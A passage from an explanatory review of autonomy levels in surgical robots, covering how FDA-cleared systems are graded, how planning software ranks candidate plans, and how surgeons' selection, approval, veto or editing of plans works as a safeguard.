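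The four separate entries are therefore more useful than their sum. Wang and colleagues describe their proposed endoscopy assistant function by function and also place it at Levels 2 to 3. They say they want it to generate options and monitor better at its current level, rather than move up to Level 4 or 5. A single level number would not show that kind of progress.

### How many robots have reached Level 3

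Lee and colleagues used their scale to grade the surgical robots that the FDA had cleared. They searched three FDA databases, most recently in December 2023, and screened 37,981 records by hand. They then reviewed 6,445 full-text reports. Since one robot can have many clearances, they grouped 1,620 of the reports by device, which left 49 robots.

| Level | Robots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 86% |
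| 2 | 4 | 8% |
| 3 | 3 | 6% |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% |

Three of the 49 robots are at Level 3. TSolution One mills bone for knee and hip replacements, the iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 positions needles for prostate biopsies, and the ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplantation. All three had clinical test data in their records, compared with 19 of the 49 overall.

Lee and colleagues see a trend towards greater autonomy. Their figures support this for Level 2, where new robots have appeared since 2017, but hardly for Level 3. The FDA first cleared the biopsy and hair robots in 2011 and TSolution One in 2015, and the review found no new Level 3 robot in the next eight years.

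The count also depends on the scale. Lee and colleagues put teleoperation at Level 1 and kept Level 0 for devices that are not robots. On Yang's scale, the da Vinci and other purely teleoperated robots among the 42 would be at Level 0. Lee and colleagues also graded each robot by its most autonomous capability and left out robots that treat tumours with radiation, because these make no incision. One researcher screened the records and identified the robots. A second reader might have graded some of them differently, particularly as the researcher also used manufacturers' websites. For example, artificial intelligence appeared in the ARTAS iX's marketing but not in its FDA summary.

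Even the three highest-graded robots fit the definition of Level 3 only loosely. A Level 3 robot must propose "various" strategies, but the review's entry for the Mona Lisa describes one biopsy plan that the user can customise. Lee and colleagues say TSolution One generates plans for each patient, although the surgeon decides where the implant goes.

The count stops in December 2023, so its percentages describe the market at that time. It includes so few robots that one more clearance at Level 3 would raise that level's share from 6% to 8%. Later writers still repeat the old figures, sometimes with a new meaning. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, gives the same 86% and 6% but describes the Level 3 robots as capable of tasks such as suturing, although none of the three sutures. The review also defines Level 3 as doing entire tasks under the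 surgeon's oversight, without mentioning that the robot proposes strategies for the surgeon to choose from.

Few laboratory systems had reached Level 3 either. In *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery* (2022), Vasey, Lippert and colleagues applied Yang's scale to 129 studies, none of them on patients, and placed 97 at Level 1, 30 at Level 2 and two at Level 3. One of the Level 3 robots planned how a flexible needle could reach several targets through a single entry point, and its developers tested it in simulation and on a phantom liver. The other planned the path of a flexible probe for brain surgery. Vasey and colleagues discuss the 2022 version of STAR as an example of many automatic functions working together, but it is not one of their two Level 3 robots.

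### Cases on which the scales disagree

STAR's autonomy level has been uncertain from the start. An editorial by Yang and colleagues cites the 2016 version as its example of Level 2, although the robot's software calculated the row of stitches itself. If the operator's go-ahead counts as approval of that row, the robot meets the editorial's definition of Level 3.

The 2022 version's developers rated it Level 3 in an early draft. It clearly meets Level 3 on Yang's scale, because the operator selected one of two plans, and it also fits Lee's Level 3. It roughly fits Level 3 on the scale by Attanasio and colleagues, since the plan could change during sewing, although the operator had to restart the planner. On Haidegger's scale it looks more like Level 2, because closing a wound is a standard example of that level and humans did most of the operation apart from the sewing.

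The 2023 version of STAR, tested on synthetic tissue, selected a single best plan itself and waited for approval. This is too much independence in planning for Lee's Level 3 and matches how Level 4 begins. But Level 4 also requires a robot that can finish without the surgeon's help, and STAR still needed a human's help with one stitch, so it fits neither level. Yang's scale puts selecting a plan and approving one in the same level, which avoids this gap but hides the difference between them.

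Researchers have assigned bone-milling robots at least three autonomy levels. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at Level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put active bone-milling robots at Level 4, because the robot removes the bone by itself once the surgeon has validated the plan and registered the patient's anatomy. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, a 2026 paper on dental implants, uses Yang's scale and assigns Level 2 to robots that prepare the jawbone according to a preoperative plan.

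These machines differ, but the disagreement is mostly about which part of the work to grade. Gumbs and colleagues grade by who cuts, while Lee and colleagues grade by who plans. For TSolution One, who plans depends on what counts as the plan. If the plan is the position of the implant, the surgeon decides it and the robot is at Level 2 on Yang's scale. If the plan is the path of the cutter, the software generates it and, as Chinzei describes for the same robot, the operator approves it, which is Level 3. Level 4 is harder to defend because the robot neither makes medical decisions, as Yang's Level 4 requires, nor does the whole operation, as Haidegger's requires.

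Gumbs and colleagues also place laser eye surgery at Level 4. The surgeon sets the parameters and fixes the eye to the machine, and the lasers then cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue beneath it in a programmed sequence. This matches Lee's Level 2 almost exactly, since the surgeon supplies the information and the machine carries out preset actions. Attanasio and colleagues would probably call it automatic rather than autonomous. Gumbs and colleagues accept that the autonomy is programmed, but reply that the machine still changes the tissue, not the surgeon's hand. They are right about execution. Grading the procedure on the IEC's four functions would leave little to dispute, because everyone could agree that the machine executes the plan and then ask separately how much of the plan it generated.

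These disputes probably concern bones and eyes because operations on them are highly structured. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) lists orthopaedic and laser eye surgery among the structured procedures that most work on surgical autonomy has focused on. In both, a machine can follow a fixed plan for a long time without needing a new one, so it can look highly autonomous while deciding very little.

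The most extreme case is the pacemaker, which Gumbs and colleagues describe as Level 5 "in all but name" because it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved. But Yang's Level 5 is a robot that can do an entire operation, perhaps every operation a general surgeon does. The levels measure both how independent a machine is and how much it can do, and a pacemaker is completely independent but does only one small job.

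### What a level leaves out

A robot's level of autonomy does not measure its risk. Chinzei calls it one of the most important messages of the IEC's document that a different degree of autonomy does not necessarily make a device riskier or safer. A robot that harvests hair follicles at Level 3 can do less damage than a teleoperated instrument next to a major artery. More autonomy can even make a device safer. The IEC notes that airlines have often added autonomy to control risk, but also that it was a major contributor to some fatal accidents. It can contribute, for example, when operators lose track of what the machine is doing. Lee and colleagues, who favour levels, agree that risk depends on the procedure.

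A robot's level also doesn't indicate how good the surgeon's choice is. A robot is Level 3 whether the surgeon compares five very different plans for half an hour or taps "accept" after two seconds. STAR's two plans differed only in the corners, yet they count as different strategies. A developer could move a robot from Lee's Level 4 to Level 3 by adding a second plan that no surgeon would pick. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 paper on robots in clinical care, proposes replacing the single label with four linked descriptions: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the work can proceed without human input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. These would show the human's role, but a record of who approves an action still doesn't show how well they checked it.

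Finally, one robot can work at several levels during the same operation. When STAR's operator takes over to move the tool, sews one stitch and hands control back, the level drops and rises again within minutes. Lee and colleagues grade a robot by its highest capability, so it gets the same level whether it uses that capability for an hour or a minute. *In vitro development of the Autonomous Colonoscope Robot System* instead grades individual trials of a robot that pushes a colonoscope through a model of the bowel. Trials that the robot completed alone were assigned Level 4, and trials in which a human had to help it past a point where the AI could not decide were assigned Level 3. The robot's developers acknowledge that this departs from the original definition. This method also gives a level only after the trial is over, which is too late for a hospital deciding how closely someone needs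 to watch the robot.

### The case for keeping levels

Those who defend autonomy levels mostly accept these limits but argue that hospitals and regulators still need a common language. Lee and colleagues want levels to be a shared baseline for standards and surgical practice. They argue that rules for each level will be necessary however regulation develops, and suggest building the surgical context into future versions of the scale. Gumbs and colleagues go further and argue that an operating room is safe only when someone has named, evaluated and governed the autonomy level of every tool in it. *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) describes a similar view among workshop participants, who held that autonomy must be measurable and clinically benchmarked before regulators and the profession will accept it.

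The argument from training is stronger, because the levels reflect changes in surgeons' work. Yang and colleagues expect specialists to shift towards diagnosis and decision-making as robots become more autonomous, and warn that manual skill may decline. A surgeon moving from a da Vinci to a robot that proposes plans needs practice in judging plans, and "Level 3" is a convenient name for that need. But the term works as a common language only if people mean the same thing by it, and the scales currently differ. A Level 3 training course based on Yang's scale would cover approving a single plan, while one based on Lee's might not.

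Levels may also help developers decide how accurate a system has to be. For example, Vasey and colleagues suggest that software that identifies the correct tissue to remove 90% of the time might be good enough at Level 3, where a human validates every plan, but not at Level 4, where a human supervises only occasionally. Their reasoning depends on the human catching most of the other 10%, because if surgeons approve those plans too, the software is no safer at Level 3 than at Level 4.

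## How other systems generate plans and carry them out

STAR had little to search through because a fixed 3 mm spacing determined where most of the stitches went. Many surgical tasks leave more freedom. A needle can reach a spot deep in the brain from thousands of points on the skull, and a radiation robot can aim its beams in too many combinations to list. Planning software for such tasks usually generates many possible plans, removes the unsafe ones and ranks the rest.

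### Constraints and costs

The software removes unsafe plans by applying hard constraints, which are rules that a plan either meets or breaks. For a needle in the brain, one constraint might be that the path stays at least 2 mm from every blood vessel on the scan. The software rejects any path that breaks this rule, however good it is in other ways.

To rank what is left, the software uses a cost function, a formula that gives each plan a single number. The lower the number, the better the plan. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

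*C*(*p*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub>(*p*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub>(*p*) + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*c*<sub>n</sub>(*p*)

Here *p* is a plan, each *c* measures one undesirable feature of it, such as its length, and each weight *w* sets how much that feature counts. Whoever sets the weights makes a medical judgement, because they decide, before the surgeon sees any plan, how many extra millimetres of brain the needle may cross to stay one millimetre further from a vessel.

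Costs can't replace constraints, because a good score on one measure can offset a bad score on another when the costs are added together. A path 1 mm from a vessel could be chosen because it is short. But constraints are crude. A 2 mm minimum rejects a path at 1.9 mm and accepts one at 2.1 mm, although the scan may not be sharp enough to show the difference. Strict constraints can also rule out every plan, and then the software has to report failure or relax a constraint. A well-designed planner uses both, with a constraint for the minimum distance and a cost that favours more distance beyond it.

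### Three needle paths to one target

Suppose a surgeon wants to place a needle deep in the brain, and three paths stay at least 2 mm from every vessel, as the constraint requires. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The vessel cost is 2 mm divided by the distance to the nearest vessel, so it is 1 at the limit and falls as the distance grows. The length cost is the path's length divided by 100 mm, since a longer path injures more tissue. The angle cost is the needle's tilt away from perpendicular to the skull, divided by 40°, because a drill that meets bone at a slant can skid. Length and angle each have a weight of 1.

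| Path | Nearest vessel (cost) | Length (cost) | Tilt (cost) | Total if vessel weight is 3 | Total if vessel weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 mm (0.20) | 90 mm (0.90) | 20° (0.50) | **2.00** | 1.60 |
| B | 4 mm (0.50) | 60 mm (0.60) | 12° (0.30) | 2.40 | **1.40** |
| C | 5 mm (0.40) | 80 mm (0.80) | 18° (0.45) | 2.45 | 1.65 |

With a vessel weight of 3, the software recommends the long path, which stays well clear of the vessels. With a weight of 1, it recommends B, which is 30 mm shorter but passes 4 mm from a vessel. The recommendation changes at a weight of about 1.67. The patient is the same in both cases, and a surgeon who sees only "recommended path: B" cannot tell how close the decision was or what it depended on.

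Path C does not have the lowest total in either case, and no choice of weights would give it the lowest. It is shorter than A and further from the vessels than B, so neither path is better than C on every measure. But the average of A's and B's costs is 0.35 for vessels, 0.75 for length and 0.40 for tilt, all lower than C's. The average of their totals is therefore lower than C's total under any weights, so at least one of them always has a lower total than C. A surgeon might still want C as a compromise, but software that shows only the plan with the lowest weighted sum will never show it.

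This is one reason to show several candidate plans. The three with the lowest totals are often nearly identical, with the second and third only a millimetre from the first, so the software has to select for difference as well as a low total. It could, for example, take the best path, discard every other path that enters the skull within 10 mm of it, and then take the best of the rest.

### Needle planners for the brain

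Yip and Das report that the NeuroMate was more accurate with a frame fixing the patient's head than when it found the head by ultrasound. The ultrasound method has an error of up to 2 mm. If the needle ends up almost 2 mm from the planned line, a path that clears a vessel by 2 mm on the screen may touch it in the patient. The planner's constraint should therefore add the expected error to the safety margin. After subtracting that error, path B's 4 mm of clearance is a little over 2 mm.

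ROBOCAST, a research system that plans a path for a flexible probe and helps to guide it into the brain, uses what Vasey and colleagues call a fuzzy risk model. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true. A path 3 mm from a vessel might count as "too close" to a degree of 0.4, and the model combines such degrees into an overall risk. This avoids a sharp cutoff that would treat 1.9 mm and 2.1 mm as opposites, though the designers still have to choose where "too close" begins and how quickly the degree falls with distance. The flexible probe also gives the system more paths to search. A rigid needle follows a straight line, whereas a flexible probe can curve around a vessel, but only as tightly as it can bend. ROBOCAST's developers tested it ex vivo, not in patients.

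### What there is to review in the robots that treat patients

The most autonomous surgical robots that the FDA has cleared all manage risk by requiring the surgeon to review and decide what the robot should carry out, as Lee and colleagues observe. But the material the surgeon reviews differs greatly from one robot to the next.

The iSR'obot Mona Lisa, for prostate biopsy, probably gives the doctor the easiest job. It proposes which spots in the prostate to sample, and the doctor can change the proposal. Every needle path runs through one virtual pivot point, so that several samples can share a single channel through the tissue. Once the pivot and the target are fixed, the needle's direction and depth follow from them, so the only decision left is where to sample, which the doctor knows about. The robot then sets the angle of a needle guide and the position of a stopper that limits how deep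 the needle goes.

With TSolution One, the surgeon can review the position of the implant, but nobody would check each of the cutter's many passes. Yip and Das cite clinical trials in which ROBODOC, the older version, left a surface that was smoother and closer to the plan than in manual surgery. These trials support trusting the robot with the passes, but they don't show whether the implant was in the best place.

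The Mako, another robot for joint replacement, instead uses the plan as a hard constraint during the cut. The surgeon pushes the cutting tool by hand and chooses its path within the planned region, and the robot resists when the tool reaches the edge. Yip and Das see little technological reason for a surgeon to hold the tool, and attribute the arrangement mostly to what the FDA was prepared to approve. That may be how it came about, but holding the tool has some use, because a surgeon who feels something wrong can stop the cut by no longer pushing, without first deciding to interrupt a machine.

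CyberKnife's plans are harder to read than a path for a cutter. Many radiation systems aim all their beams at one common point, which suits a round tumour. CyberKnife's planner, CARABEAMER, does not require a common point, so it can spread the dose more evenly over an irregular tumour. No one can judge such a plan beam by beam, but the surgeon can check the beams' combined dose and see, for instance, whether part of the tumour gets too little. The plan also depends heavily on the surgeon's outlines on the scan, because the planner is not set to spare an organ that nobody has marked.

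CyberKnife also adjusts its aim without the surgeon approving each change. The patient is not held in place, and the system takes X-ray images to locate the tumour only at intervals. Between images, it calculates the tumour's position from optical markers on a close-fitting vest, which move as the patient breathes. The surgeon has in effect approved a set of beams relative to the tumour, and the robot moves the beams with it. STAR, by contrast, prompted its operator to approve a new plan when the bowel had moved more than 3 mm. The difference is reasonable as long as the tumour only shifts with breathing. If the tumour changes shape, moving the same beams with it isn't enough.

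The manufacturer of the ARTAS iX hair transplant robot says its software analyses and tracks each follicle, adjusts for the patient's movements, keeps a map of past and future grafts, and lines up the tool at the best angle. A transplant often needs more than a thousand grafts, so the doctor can hardly approve each one, and instead supervises something closer to a rule for picking follicles than a plan. This works partly because one bad choice wastes only one follicle, and the doctor can see a bad pattern forming and stop.

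In waterjet surgery of the prostate, the AquaBeam robot combines a camera view with ultrasound so that the team can draw a treatment map for each patient. The robot then removes the mapped tissue with a jet of water, without heat. Its manufacturer, PROCEPT BioRobotics, markets a newer model, HYDROS, as having AI treatment planning. When software draws the map, the surgeon's task becomes correcting it, and the surgeon may accept a slightly wrong line that they would not have drawn themselves.

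### A knee robot that saws by itself

Monogram's knee robot, mBôs, plans from a CT scan and cuts bone with a saw. The implant maker Zimmer Biomet bought Monogram in October 2025 (Zimmer Biomet, 2025). The FDA cleared a semi-autonomous version of the robot in March 2025, and Zimmer Biomet (2026) said a "surgeon-guided, fully autonomous" version was in clinical trials in February 2026.

MedTech Dive reports that the autonomous version operated on its first patient at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India, before the sale was complete. Monogram called this the first fully autonomous saw-based robotic knee replacement. The qualifier "saw-based" is needed because ROBODOC and its successors had already been milling bone autonomously for years. The trial covers 102 knee replacements at several Indian sites, with three months of follow-up, which is long enough to detect infections and early fractures but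 much too short to show how well an implant lasts.

In April, Zimmer Biomet (2026) reported that it had finished enrolling patients, so follow-up of the last of them should have ended by about the end of July 2026. On its *ZBH Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company said it still expected US approval and a launch of the semi-autonomous version in early 2027. The FDA had already cleared a semi-autonomous version, so the one Zimmer Biomet plans to sell presumably differs enough to need another clearance.

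On 6 November 2026, Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy", which it describes in a footnote as an "aspirational framework" and not a product. The announcement contains no results from the Indian trial, but it is useful because it shows what a large manufacturer wants to develop. The framework has three parts. In "Predict", software would analyse the patient's data, simulate surgical options and recommend plans that fit the surgeon's goals. In "Perform", a robot would carry out defined tasks under the surgeon's oversight. In "Recover", software would follow the patient's recovery and use what it learned to improve later plans.

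The ROSA Knee robot is already sold with software that automates kinematic alignment, a way of choosing the implant's position that aims to put the joint back where it was before arthritis. Some surgeons aim for a straight leg instead. Automating either method fixes the plan's target, which matters much more than a weight in a cost function, so the surgeon needs to know which target the software used.

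The announcement describes software that recommends plans and, in the second part, a robot that carries out "the surgeon's plan", but it doesn't describe how the surgeon accepts one. The third part has a separate problem, because recovery data show how the chosen plans turned out but not how the rejected ones would have. If surgeons nearly always accept the first recommendation, the software will learn very little about the alternatives, and its record will seem to support its recommendations.

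### Robots that choose the next step in words

All of these planners work out all or most of a plan before the robot acts. Software can also learn which move to make next. The flexible-needle robot that Vasey and colleagues placed at Level 3 uses Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how good the results of each possible move tend to be. The values it learns would mean little to a surgeon. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot from Johns Hopkins, outputs its choice of step in words instead.

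*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between two neural networks. The upper network generates an instruction in English from the video, and the lower one turns it into movements of a da Vinci robot. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, the upper network takes the five latest camera frames every three seconds and produces the next step (such as "place second clip on left tube"), a yes-or-no flag for whether something needs correcting, and a correction (such as "move right arm to the right"). The lower network then generates about two seconds of motion, following the correction if the flag is yes and the next step otherwise.

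The training data came from about 17 hours of operations on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. According to the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), some recordings show a task done normally, while in others the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers and then showed how to recover. The team included these recoveries because errors add up over a long procedure. If each of 17 steps worked 98% of the time and the robot could never retry, it would finish only about 71% of operations.

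SRT-H completed all eight tests on excised pig gallbladders without human correction, though people loaded the clips and changed the tools. The upper network picked the right next step 97% of the time and the right value of the flag 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction, out of 18 possible kinds, only 70% of the time. A wrong correction probably did little harm because a new instruction came three seconds later. The eight successes are encouraging but statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 31%. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance but was nearly 41% slower. Neither clipped or cut anything in that comparison, so that both could work on the same tissue.

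As tested, SRT-H did not ask for approval. It accepts spoken commands and corrections, such as "move the left arm a bit to the left" (Cosmos, *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*), but continues unless someone speaks. If it had to propose each step and wait for an answer, then at one instruction every three seconds the surgeon would have to respond 20 times a minute. Waiting only before the steps that can't be undone, here mainly the clips and the cuts, would be more practical.

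Even then, approving the words would not be the same as approving the movement. In one video on the project page, the clip applier moves to clip both tubes when it should clip only one, and the upper network corrects it. A surgeon who had read "clip the left tube" beforehand would have had no reason to object, because the sentence gives only the aim of the step and the error was in where the jaws would close.

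Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ArthroCut*, apply a similar idea to knee replacement but add hard constraints. They used records from 21 real operations to train a model that handles both images and text. The model uses the scan, the planned cuts, the tracking data and the video to write short commands to move, align or cut, each with numerical values. A filter blocks any command that breaks the rules, such as a cut before a valid alignment. The same kind of constraint removes needle paths too close to a vessel, but here the software applies it to one command at a time.

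ArthroCut's success rate was 86% in seven bench trials on an artificial knee. A trial counted as a success if the robot made all six cuts and the cut surfaces were, on average, close enough to the planned ones. This average could hide one bad cut, which can be enough to spoil the fit of an implant. The filter also can't catch a mistake in the plan itself. It can make sure that the saw is lined up with the planned surface, but if that surface is wrong for the patient, the filter will let the robot cut in the wrong place.

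A later system shows how much these results depend on test conditions. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a robot that removes the appendix in live animals. It learned from surgeons using ordinary hand-held instruments fitted with sensors, so nobody had to record demonstrations on a robot. The software meant to recognise the next phase of the operation failed with the camera used in the live operations, so the surgeon chose the phase instead. The developers also found that training the robot first on tissue outside the body changed none of its decisions in the live animals. This is a reason for caution about SRT-H, which was trained and tested only on tissue outside the body, though the two robots learned different operations from different kinds of data.

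### One step at a time, or the whole plan at once

A complete plan shows the surgeon the intended result before the operation begins. With TSolution One, for example, the surgeon sees where the implant will sit before any bone is removed. A surgeon supervising SRT-H sees only the next step, such as placing a clip. Each step can look reasonable and still cause a problem later, for instance if the first clip leaves too little room for the scissors. The surgeon might notice this only when it is time to cut, with the clip already in place. This risk is limited in the gallbladder task because the surgeon knows the order of the steps. It would be greater in an operation where the next step depends on what the surgeon finds.

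Planning step by step keeps each proposal recent. A complete plan may be out of date by the time the robot acts, whereas SRT-H checks the scene again every three seconds. In one demonstration, the team simulated blood with red dye, which was absent from the networks' training data, and the robot still performed well. A complete plan based on an image taken before the dye was added might have been useless.

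Complete plans make it much easier to compare options. The surgeon in the needle example can compare 10 mm of clearance with 4 mm and decide whether the longer path is worth it. SRT-H issues one instruction at a time, without such figures. It also has no visible weights. If a surgeon thinks a needle planner's paths run too close to vessels, someone can raise the vessel weight and run the planner again. A surgeon who thinks SRT-H works too close to the liver can tell it to move farther away, but changing how it usually behaves would take new training data.

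Surgeons also have less time to judge a step proposed during an operation than a plan made beforehand. They can study the plan for a knee operation before the patient is asleep and ask a colleague about it. When a system proposes a step during the operation, the instruments are already inside the patient, and every pause makes the operation longer.

The two newest designs described here don't fully follow either approach. ArthroCut keeps the planned cuts fixed and lets the network choose only the movements that carry them out, so a surgeon could approve the cuts in advance. In the appendix operations, the surgeon chose each phase and the robot worked out the movements within it. A software failure forced the team into this second arrangement, but it gives the surgeon a decision that is easy to understand and comes up only a few times in an operation. The surgeon also has to judge when a phase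 is properly finished, because the robot will start the next one on command even if the tissue isn't ready.

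## What the surgeon's choice can and cannot do

A surgeon can influence a robot's plan by choosing among several, accepting or refusing one, stopping one before it starts, or changing it. Each option gives a different kind of control, but none prevents mistakes if the surgeon can't tell a good plan from a bad one.

### Selection, approval, veto and editing

The usual way of telling these apart comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. It proposed ten levels for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. According to Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), Sheridan and Verplank built the levels by assigning five verbs ("gets", "selects", "starts", "approves"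 and "tells") to either the person or the computer. At the lower levels, the computer offers options and the person picks one. At higher levels, the computer picks an option but acts only if the person approves. Above those, it picks, tells the person, and acts unless the person stops it in time. At the top level, it decides everything and doesn't have to tell anyone.

The step from approval to veto looks small, but it changes what happens when the surgeon does nothing.

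| Form | What the surgeon does | If the surgeon does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Picks one of two or more plans | The robot waits | STAR's two rows of stitches on phantoms |
| Approval | Accepts or refuses one plan | The robot waits | STAR's single row for closing the top of the vagina |
| Veto | Stops a plan within a time limit | The robot starts | An imaginary robot that sews after a ten-second countdown |
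| Editing | Changes a plan before accepting it | The robot waits | Moving a biopsy target that the Mona Lisa proposed |

If a robot carries out its plan unless the surgeon vetoes it before a countdown ends, the surgeon may let the time run out because the plan is good, or because a vessel has started to bleed and nobody is looking at the screen. A record of the operation would look the same in both cases. A veto therefore suits steps the surgeon can undo, such as moving the camera, much better than clipping or cutting. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, used a similar arrangement in its tests. It carried on unless someone spoke, but it set no fixed time for objections.

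Editing gives the surgeon the most control, but it creates a plan that the software hasn't checked. In the needle example, moving the entry point a few millimetres to avoid a scar could bring the path within 2 mm of a vessel. The software should therefore recheck its constraints after every change and show the surgeon what got worse. Editing is also harder than refusing, because the surgeon has to know what would be better rather than only suspect that something is wrong.

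### Catching errors and settling differences

The surgeon's choice can catch a bad plan or settle a question on which competent surgeons or patients differ. Knee replacement needs both. If the software has misread the scan and tilted the implant by 6°, every surgeon would want to stop the plan. But surgeons differ on whether to aim for a straight leg or the joint's original alignment, and a patient who has heard the case for each may have a preference too. A good planner could produce a sound plan for either, so turning one down doesn't mean the surgeon has found an error.

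Airline pilots disagree in a similar way. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), 30 professional pilots each used one of three versions of route-planning software to replan four flights around bad weather. On the fourth flight, passing north of a single storm near Dallas saved about 2% of the fuel and three minutes, but the storm was drifting north. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south, and three kept to the original route. The researchers could not tell whether the pilots valued safety differently or expected different weather. This distinction matters in surgery too, because evidence can settle a disagreement about what will happen to a knee but not about which result is better.

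Settling a disagreement and catching an error call for different sets of candidate plans. To settle a disagreement, the plans should differ on the disputed point and be labelled to show how, for example with one knee plan for each alignment. To catch an error, the plans should be unlikely to all be wrong at once. If two knee plans used different alignments but the same faulty registration, choosing between them would not protect against the registration error.

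They also need to be handled at different times. A patient can help choose an alignment a week before the operation, but not under anaesthetic. An error may appear only when the robot measures the tissue in the operating room.

Better software should gradually reduce the need to catch errors, but even a planner that never made a mistake would have to be given an alignment to aim for. Settling differences over that alignment therefore seems to be a more lasting reason to offer several plans than catching errors.

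### What the safety argument assumes

Developers and regulators usually have error-catching in mind when they treat the surgeon's choice as a safeguard. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The set of candidates contains an acceptable plan.
2. The surgeon can tell it from the others.
3. The surgeon has the time, and a reason, to look.
4. Refusing all the plans is easy.
5. The robot does what the surgeon chose.

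If the set contains no acceptable plan, the surgeon can refuse them all. The choice provides no such backup if any of the other four premises fails, so the patient then depends on someone noticing the problem while the robot is moving.

### An acceptable plan in the set

Software is most likely to miss the right plan for unusual patients, who are also the patients for whom a surgeon most needs good options. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, found this pattern in software that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Using the records of 6,928 patients, they estimated how well the software's recommendations would have worked and compared this with the doctors' actual treatment, on a score that combines survival with changes in how ill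 the patient was. The software scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors overall, but 2.98 points lower for patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems. That lower score could be due to chance, but the software did significantly worse relative to the doctors in these patients than in the rest.

Conformal prediction addresses this premise by producing sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate, say 95%. A classifier first gives every possible answer a score between 0 and 1. The developers collect calibration cases, for which they know the right answer, and record how far the right answer's score fell short of 1 in each. They then set a cutoff that covers about 95% of these shortfalls. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) describes an experiment with photographs that used 120 calibration cases.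 With that many cases, the cutoff for a 95% rate is the 115th smallest shortfall. For each new case, the system shows every answer whose shortfall is no larger than the cutoff, which may mean one answer for an easy case and five for a hard one.

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have collected, and it holds for calibration sets of any size. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small. If a hospital has only 19 cases, the cutoff is the largest of the 19 shortfalls, and the average is still 95%. But the hospital has only one calibration set, and there is about a 14% chance (0.9<sup>19</sup>) that the resulting prediction sets will contain the right answer less than 90% of the time. This problem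 mostly disappears with large calibration sets.

Conformal prediction is harder to apply to surgical plans. A photograph has one right label from a short list, whereas a needle can take thousands of paths to its target, several of them acceptable. Someone would have to judge which paths were acceptable in past patients, although each patient received only one. The 95% figure also applies only if new patients resemble the calibration cases, and even then it is an average across all patients, so the misses could be concentrated in the difficult ones. Conformal prediction would help most when there are few options, such as implant sizes.

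For other plans, a better safeguard is to let the software report that it has found no acceptable plan and let the surgeon add their own.

### Telling it from the others

Sivaraman and colleagues also tested how doctors used the software's advice. They gave 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult sepsis cases each. One group saw a single recommendation, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw treatments to avoid. Each physician got no advice in one randomly chosen case. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

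| What the physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Treatments to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw treatments to avoid. The difference between one recommendation and several options could be due to chance, and no group differed significantly from physicians who got no advice. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that offering options makes people choose better, though it doesn't show that offering options is worse than offering one plan.

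Physicians who saw one recommendation often did well by changing it. The possible treatments formed a grid, with the amount of fluid along one side and the amount of the drugs along the other. When the recommendation was poor, these physicians tended to move to a neighbouring square, and those who did chose the optimal treatment far more often than those who moved further away. Physicians who saw several options were more likely to take one of them, whether or not the options were good. One complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

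This is an argument for letting surgeons edit the plans. The physicians could choose any treatment on the grid, while a surgeon who can only select must take one of the plans on the screen. The comparison has limits, because the physicians were working from written cases and the study deliberately tested the advice where it was weak. Moving one square on a treatment grid is also much simpler than moving a cut in bone, which may affect how all the other cuts fit.

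Layton and colleagues found that even an expert who compares several plans can choose a bad one. In their experiment, one group of ten pilots drew every route themselves, and the computer calculated fuel and time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain, and the last ten received a suggested route automatically. On the third flight, the automatic suggestion passed between two large thunderstorms because the software treated the weather forecast as certain. One pilot who drew their own routes chose this path, compared with three who could ask for a route and four who received the suggestion.

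Most pilots who got the suggestion looked at alternatives. Several drew a route to the west, rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence towards the end, and went back to the computer's route without examining that one as strictly. At least one said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. A surgeon could make the same mistake by rejecting a needle path for its length and then accepting the software's first suggestion without checking what lies along it.

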